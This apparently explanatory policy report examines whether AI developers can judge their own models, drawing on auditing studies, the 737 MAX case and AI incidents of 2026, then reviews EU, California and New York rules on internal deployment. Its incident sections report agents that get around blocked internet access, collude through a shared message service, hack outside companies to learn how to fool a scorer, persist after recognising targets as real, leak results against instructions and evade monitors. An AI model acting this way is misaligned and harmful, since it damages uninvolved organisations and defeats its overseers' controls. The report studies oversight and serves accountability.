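People also seem to judge rules differently when the rules apply to them. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners were biased when judging conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions. One of the researchers, George Loewenstein, said the idea came from hearing objections to a hospital's new policy and wondering whether they would seem as ridiculous if they were about a different field. He still thought professionals should help draft the rules, a role that many critics of AI companies would also leave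 to developers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors worked and measured the results, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants there to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These safeguards did not work very well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not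 taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants in two industrial regions to keep the ordinary system or switch to a reformed one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
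| Re-checks | None that auditors were told about | Unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of readings |
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also re-checked some plants in the ordinary group, without telling the auditors in advance, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

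For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the ordinary system reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. The auditors apparently chose numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many soot readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. This result is more hopeful than the advisers' experiment, because it shows that changing working conditions can make reports more truthful even if people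 find it hard to drop a client's point of view.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted less on average than those in the ordinary group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution a lot but often stayed over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report. The regulator warned the plant that it would be closed, or ordered its power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping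 the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They suggest that the parts depend on one another. Central payment alone would let a plant shop around for a lenient auditor. Higher fees alone would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

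Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. When they began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the ordinary group. The researchers did not randomly choose which auditors got bonuses, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing makes the bonuses a likely cause.

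The experiment ran for two years in one Indian state, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have started to collude. A plant's soot is also much easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Audits by a separate company were often worthless when the audited company chose and paid the auditor, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI.

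Yet the ordinary auditors were right more often than they were wrong. The re-checks found about 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. If the auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, then roughly two-thirds of the readings they passed were within the limit. But the regulator could not tell which ones, which shows how a biased assessor can be right most of the time and still be of little use to anyone looking for violations.

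### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In Gujarat the auditors at least worked for separate firms, whereas American aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of this going wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

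The US House transportation committee found in its final report, published in September 2020, that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

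An international panel of aviation regulators convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Because the FAA had delegated certification work, it lacked the knowledge it needed to notice a mistake.

One disaster does not show that delegation usually fails. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while commercial flying became very safe, and it would have needed far more engineers to do everything itself. But unlike a developer applying its own voluntary safety framework, those employees worked under government rules and a regulator that could ground the aircraft.

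### When an outsider assessed the same model

The closest thing to a re-check in AI is an outside evaluator's review of a model or safety claim that the developer has already judged. The few public cases mostly involve Anthropic, partly because it has published more of this material than its rivals.

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, and wrote that its own staff had seen similar behaviour and agreed that the early version was unsuitable for release. Anthropic later released a version that it believed had largely fixed the problem, and it alone decided that this version was good enough.

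METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, in 2025, concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. METR found the second report, on automated research, inadequately supported. It agreed only tentatively with Anthropic about Mythos 5.

In these cases, the outsiders doubted Anthropic's reasons more often than its conclusions. The company may have been mostly right but judged its own evidence too generously, or the evaluators may have seen too little to prove it wrong. The Gujarat researchers could tell these explanations apart because they had thousands of readings and a second measurement from the same chimney or drain. A handful of cases from one unusually open company cannot show how often developers in general are wrong about their models.

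Comparisons between AI tests are also harder to interpret. A developer and an evaluator may use different tasks, model versions, or safeguards, so they can reach different results without either being biased. If a model fails a task in the developer's test but succeeds in an outsider's, the outsider may have given it better tools or more time. David Rein avoided this problem during his three weeks at Anthropic because he looked for vulnerabilities in systems that the company's own staff had also examined, and the staff could check any he found.

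### Who gets to look

Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. Readers therefore often cannot tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

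This makes published agreement less reassuring than it looks. If an evaluator found serious problems in three of ten models, and the developers let it publish all seven favourable reports but only one of the unfavourable ones, the public would see one bad result in eight instead of three in ten. The public would get the wrong impression even if every published report were honest.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. Current audits reach the first level at best, and the researchers think the top two are not yet technically or organisationally possible. An outside evaluation of an AI model today is therefore closer to an expert's reading of the company's evidence than to the unannounced measurements in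 Gujarat.

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has the same reason to please its clients as the Gujarat auditors had, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently. But refusing fees removes only part of the problem. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer will give it less time with the next model, even if no one has threatened this.

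Researchers without an agreement with a developer can test the public version of a model, but doing so may break its terms of service. None of seven leading developers was found to fully protect such research, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by Kevin Klyman and colleagues, describes the obstacles. At the time, companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) to look for threats to national security. Researchers who tried risked a ban or legal action, and companies had sometimes suspended people who reported flaws.

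The same companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid for reports of security flaws. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have had more protection, including companies' voluntary promises not to take legal action against them and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for work on AI safety.

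Developers have since created more exceptions, but OpenAI's October 2026 policy still forbids unsolicited safety testing. Some restriction can reasonably be defended, because a company that sees someone asking for help with a nerve agent can't easily tell whether that person is a researcher or intends to poison people. But restricting testing also lets the company choose many of the people who might prove it wrong. Stanford HAI adds that developers do not release their internal safety tests in a form that others can reproduce, so outsiders can't easily check the original results either.

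### Outsiders' own interests

Outsiders can be just as biased as developers. A watchdog that exists to expose broken promises gets more attention and probably more donations when it finds one. Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would benefit from a larger market for audits. Even a regulator can favour the company it oversees. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

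Developers do not always judge in their own favour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic agreed with Apollo that an early version of its model was unfit for release. Judgments like these are easier to make when test results are clear. The auditors in the first experiment judged cases that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. A developer probably has the most room to favour itself when it decides whether an increase in capability is "meaningful" or whether a rule covers a particular product.

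The advisers' experiment gives some reason to think that outsiders can help even if they are not neutral. The buyers' advisers were slightly further from the professors' valuation than the sellers' advisers, but in the opposite direction. The midpoint between the two groups' averages was $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. A sceptical evaluator could correct a developer's optimism in a similar way. However, both groups of advisers had read the same information about the company, whereas an AI evaluator usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show.

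## Has running models without public safeguards harmed outsiders?

When a developer misjudges its own model, people outside the company may be harmed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes how this could happen before a model goes on sale. Testing a toy before sale protects most of the people at risk, because a badly made toy mainly endangers the child who plays with it. A powerful model can endanger strangers while it is still inside the company, if someone steals it, staff misuse it, or agents pursue goals that nobody intended. In 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least four organisations that had no part in those tests.

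### What developers said they required

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked five developers how they protected models in broad internal use. One company had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal use, while another said it took the same care with internal use as with external use. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework's rule for "Critical" models and said it had none. When the institute asked which safeguards it required, OpenAI referred back to that answer.

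The institute also gave companies a list of safeguards to tick. Companies ticked limits on who could use helpful-only models, protections against misuse, and keeping logs for at least 30 days. None ticked checking all internal use for abnormal activity or monitoring it live. The companies may have done more than they ticked, but their answers gave outsiders little reason to expect that anyone would notice if a model misbehaved during a test.

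Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That is much shorter than the six months OpenAI spent with GPT-4, but a company can now run thousands of agents at once, so a model can do far more in a week.

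Some models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In OpenAI's case, a research prototype that only a few employees used did most of the damage.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It tested the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sells to customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the tests ran without several safeguards that its products have. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds and the second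 model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI could have used another safeguard: monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which already covered most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors did not run on these tests.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, though OpenAI had meant to block their access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face in search of useful material about the test.

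The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They also used four accounts on other services, one of them as a relay for the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and informed law enforcement. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The harm was therefore limited, but Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any of this, had to spend time and money stopping it.

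Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement a day later.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models had blocked its requests, and it said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Even so, OpenAI's agents had attacked without such safeguards, while Hugging Face could not get them lifted to defend itself. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to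 its programme for trusted security users.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table draws on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how significant this was |
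| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service and overloaded it | Staff rebuilt the service and fixed the known flaws, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

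The June alert is especially important for judging what went wrong because staff made a decision that no classifier would have corrected. OpenAI's equipment had worked, and staff had correctly traced the activity to agents in a test, but they let the test continue.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

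The agents attacked another company mostly to learn how an automated scorer would check their work, so that they could fool it. The attack did not raise their test scores. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

This review was more independent than OpenAI's own report, but OpenAI decided what it would cover. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings. Wijk and colleagues report that they spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the prototype themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

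### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but even a rate that low produces several victims when a company runs this many tests.

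The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure the models' underlying ability. They kept their safety training. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open.

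Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it continued even after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

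Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic contrasts this with OpenAI's case because its own review found the intrusions before any victim complained. It deserves credit for looking and for publishing its findings. But the earliest intrusion dated from April, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

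### A public body's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its hacking tests. The institute had left the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic notes that the institute, unlike Anthropic, had given the model internet access on purpose. In 122 runs with the classifiers off, the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, all in 10 runs.

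The institute sells no models and has no competitors, yet it tested under much the same conditions as the developers, which supports their claim that such tests have a real purpose. The results also show that public ownership does not make a test safe, since about one run in twelve included something the institute had not approved, even though no connection was misconfigured. Without matching runs with the classifiers on, these figures can't show how much difference the classifiers would have made.

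### Did the missing safeguards cause the harm?

A customer whose agents did these things would have broken the developers' usage policies, even if a contractor had left a connection open. The classifiers on the public versions would have made the attack much harder to start.

However, almost all of Anthropic's 141,006 runs harmed nobody, so testing without public safeguards does not usually lead to a break-in. The intrusions happened when containment also failed. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the software around them, while Anthropic's agents used a connection that should not have been there. OpenAI had also trained its prototype in ways that sometimes rewarded cheating, then gave it tasks that may have been impossible to solve without cheating.

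These explanations can both be true, and identifying what triggered the harm does not excuse a missing safeguard. It is more useful to ask which of the missing safeguards would have prevented the harm, and whether the test required the developer to do without them.

OpenAI says the classifiers on its products would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Anthropic says its public safeguards "would have blocked the behaviors identified". Both claims are plausible, but the classifiers would have prevented the harm largely by blocking the test itself. The exemption may still have been justified, even though the attacks could not have happened in this form without it.

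OpenAI's other evidence is more informative. After the attack, it built a test of how often models break into systems outside their task. Giving the models the instructions and software setup of its public products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold cut would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Seven could still have done damage, but with far less help. OpenAI also ran its action-reviewing model on some records from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

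The monitors that read models' reasoning might have helped most. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this attack, an advantage the July version would not have had. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff had received one and let the test continue.

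No outsider has publicly confirmed any of these estimates. Alan Chan of GovAI said that running with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, but Gioino notes that Chan did not point to a specific case. The companies have some interest in saying that their public safeguards would have worked, since it reassures customers. But saying so also means admitting that they ran their own tests without protections that could have spared the victims, which makes it less likely that they invented the claim.

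The evidence suggests that the companies exempted themselves from more than they needed to. They had to switch off the classifiers, but they could still have monitored the tests, because monitoring alone does not lower a model's score. Anthropic could also have stated the limits of the exercise. It thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly said which systems it could attack. Anthropic says testing without the public safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

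Safeguards would not have removed the underlying fault in the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour so far from what it intended. A company that does not expect this behaviour has less reason to pay for monitors and stronger isolation, although it tests the model because it does not yet know what the model can do.

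### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted access to its weights. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic later revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. These pauses were expensive, and no court had ordered them.

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors to run on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra and similar models, the requirement covers all tool use. When the monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If that alert counted as severe enough, the new rule would have required them to pause the test unless they could show in time that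 the alarm was false.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned new rules for outside testers before restarting, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic also added real-time monitoring and more secure test environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for another target.

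Both companies kept their exemption for testing without classifiers and added more protection around that testing, which fits the evidence about what went wrong. It is too early to say how well this works. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again escaped a test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

### The incidents nobody hears about

These cases are not a random sample of what happens inside AI companies. The public heard about OpenAI's attack after a victim with good detection systems noticed it, and about Anthropic's because the company reviewed its records. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed and might never have found out without that review.

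Other incidents took longer to become public. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private. The disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident, by Transformer's calculation. In the meantime OpenAI had publicised the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning what had happened.

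METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The full number is probably much larger. Mother Jones, citing Axios, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got past monitors or other restrictions. Axios' sources said most of the results were not public and that the cases were not known to have caused tangible harm.

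The published cases may be worse than the typical incident, because a break-in at another company is harder to conceal than an agent cheating on a task without harming anyone. They are also weak evidence of which developers are safest, because Anthropic found six break-ins only by reviewing 141,006 runs, and a developer that never checked its records would have had none to report.

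## Do laws reach what developers do with their own models?

A law could require every developer to check its test records and report what it found, so that a company that checks carefully would no longer look worse than one that never checks. The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most capable AI models. But legislators wrote many of the duties in these laws with released products in mind, and they are hard to apply to a model that stays inside the company.

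A developer's exemption for itself can survive a new law in several ways. If the law covers only products on the market, it does not apply until the developer releases one. If the law exempts research, the developer can call much of its internal work research. If the law requires the developer to follow a safety framework but lets the developer write that framework, the developer can include the exemption in it.

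Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but counts a model as deployed only when people can access it outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally might still have to hand over the model's code and weights on request, but the ban would not apply to it.

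### "Own use" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. Its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", though the Act does not mention internal deployment by name. On a plain reading, a developer that gives an internal coding assistant to engineers in its Dublin office has put that system into service.

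*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides, updating a memorandum that Apollo Research published in December 2025. Besides "own use", Pistillo finds three routes to coverage. The Act applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include the Dublin office. It also applies when a system runs elsewhere but people use its output in the EU, for example if the assistant runs in California and sends research results to Dublin. The third route is that "placing on the market" could include supplying a system for use in the company's own business. Pistillo doubts this last reading because few people would describe an internal tool as on the market.

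The main difficulty is that the Act treats systems and models differently. A model is roughly the trained weights, and a system is the model plus the software and tools that let it do things. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only once the developer places them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that. A developer could therefore argue that its unreleased model is outside the Act, however its staff use it.

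Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Nearly all useful internal deployment involves a system, because engineers can do little with a model's weights alone. To write research code, for example, a model needs access to files, computing power and a way to run programs.

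But another sentence in Recital 97 helps the developer. Under it, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this only in a footnote, though it may be the best argument against his conclusion. A recital can't override the Act's articles, so a court might give the sentence little weight, but it would then have to be just as cautious about the sentence Pistillo relies on. The outcome may depend on what "essential" means. A developer would find it hard to call a model's work inessential if the model writes most of the code for its next product, but would have a good case if the model only summarises staff meetings.

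Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), says the Act probably covers most internal deployment but still calls this "an open question". Kwon and Casper read the Act similarly, but they cite the memorandum for that reading, so their agreement adds little independent support.

### The Act's research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A tool that scientists use could qualify under Article 2(6), while Article 2(8) covers the work of building it.

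Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts only AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Claude would not qualify, because Anthropic also sells it. A model that a company trained only to speed up its own AI research is a harder case. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into service, but the Act defines neither term.

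Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction between scientific and product research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo concludes that the scale and purpose of AI research could matter in the same way. Training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception in the laboratory would be scientific. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

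He also gives reasons to be careful with the comparison. Scientific research can be enormous, and the team behind one of the papers that announced the Higgs boson had about 3,000 members. The EU's data-protection law does not mention scale in its description of scientific research. But purpose is an unreliable test by itself, because a researcher working out of curiosity may discover a better way to train models, and her employer may use it in a product a year later.

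How much Article 2(8) exempts depends on whether internal use counts as putting a system into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start relying on the system. If it doesn't, a company could use a model for two years, call the whole period development, and have no obligations under the Act until release. Even on the stricter reading, it is unclear how much of the earlier work is exempt. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 ran on a prototype that OpenAI was still testing.

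### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a few weeks after a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them was published. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and only for models that the Act covers. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. The Code therefore can't settle whether the Act covers an internal model, but it makes the answer more important, because the answer also determines whether a signatory must follow the Code for that model.

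For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories promise to assess the risks throughout the models' lives, including during development. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. It also requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop other models, which would include much of what Anthropic does with Claude.

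However, signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. They have to send regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model stays inside the company, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus a report if something went seriously wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues are more optimistic and read the Code as requiring risk reports on internal use. The two readings are compatible if an internal system can count as being on the market, which is the question Pistillo raises.

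### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also describe how they review risks and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

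Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of these internal risks. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on serious incidents, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the summaries.

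New York's law sets nearly the same duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and they need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule. They must also file a statement with the office, identifying themselves and their main owners, before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

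In both states, a developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but neither state sets a minimum standard for most of what the framework says. A developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A company and its critics can also read the same sentence of a framework in opposite ways, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

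Both laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they exclude third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The exclusion seems sensible for a team of outside testers, but it probably also means that giving a model to the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms would not count as deployment.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on older laws. SB 53's duty to report serious incidents would have been an awkward basis for the suit, because breaking into another company's servers does not by itself trigger that duty. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth involves a model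 that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents got past its block on internet access, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also make its own rules. The office could therefore clarify vague terms in the law without waiting for the legislature. It may also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

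### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

One such term is "extensively", which neither state defines. Kwon and Casper use it as an example of unclear scope, the first of three gaps they find in these laws. Use could range from fifty engineers trying a new model for an afternoon to the whole company relying on it for a month, and the laws do not specify where in that range it becomes extensive. The developer has to decide when its use has reached that point, and it has an obvious reason to decide late.

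Another gap is that the laws rely on assessments at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company need not disclose anything if it judged each change too small to matter. Suppose the company treats any improvement below 5% as minor, and the model gets 4% better at a dangerous task every week. After twelve weeks the model is 60% better, though no weekly improvement reached 5%. The EU's Code requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, which is better than relying on fixed dates, but the developer still decides what is material.

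The last gap is in what regulators know about internal models. When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and rivals all learn something about it, but outsiders don't get this information about an internal model. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a model's code and weights, but only if it knew whom to ask. Any regulator can name the leading developers, and New York will require them to register, but regulators may not know which models those developers have. Until Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, a regulator with the power to demand its records might not have known the model existed. Quarterly summaries help, but neither state requires developers to include the underlying test data, so officials have little to check the summaries against.

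SB 53 gives employees who work on the risk of serious incidents a way to fill this gap. They can report a substantial danger to California's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law has no equivalent.

### Six weeks of internal use

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It trains a model above the states' computing threshold, uses the model to write most of the company's research code for six weeks, and then puts it on sale. The company has signed the EU's Code, and New York's law is in force.

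| Stage | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Article 2(8) may exempt the work, but the Code expects risk assessment during development | The company's published framework already applies | The same, and the company must already have filed its statement |
| First day of internal use | Duties begin if this is "own use" in Dublin | Review of risks and safeguards, if the use is "extensive" | The same |
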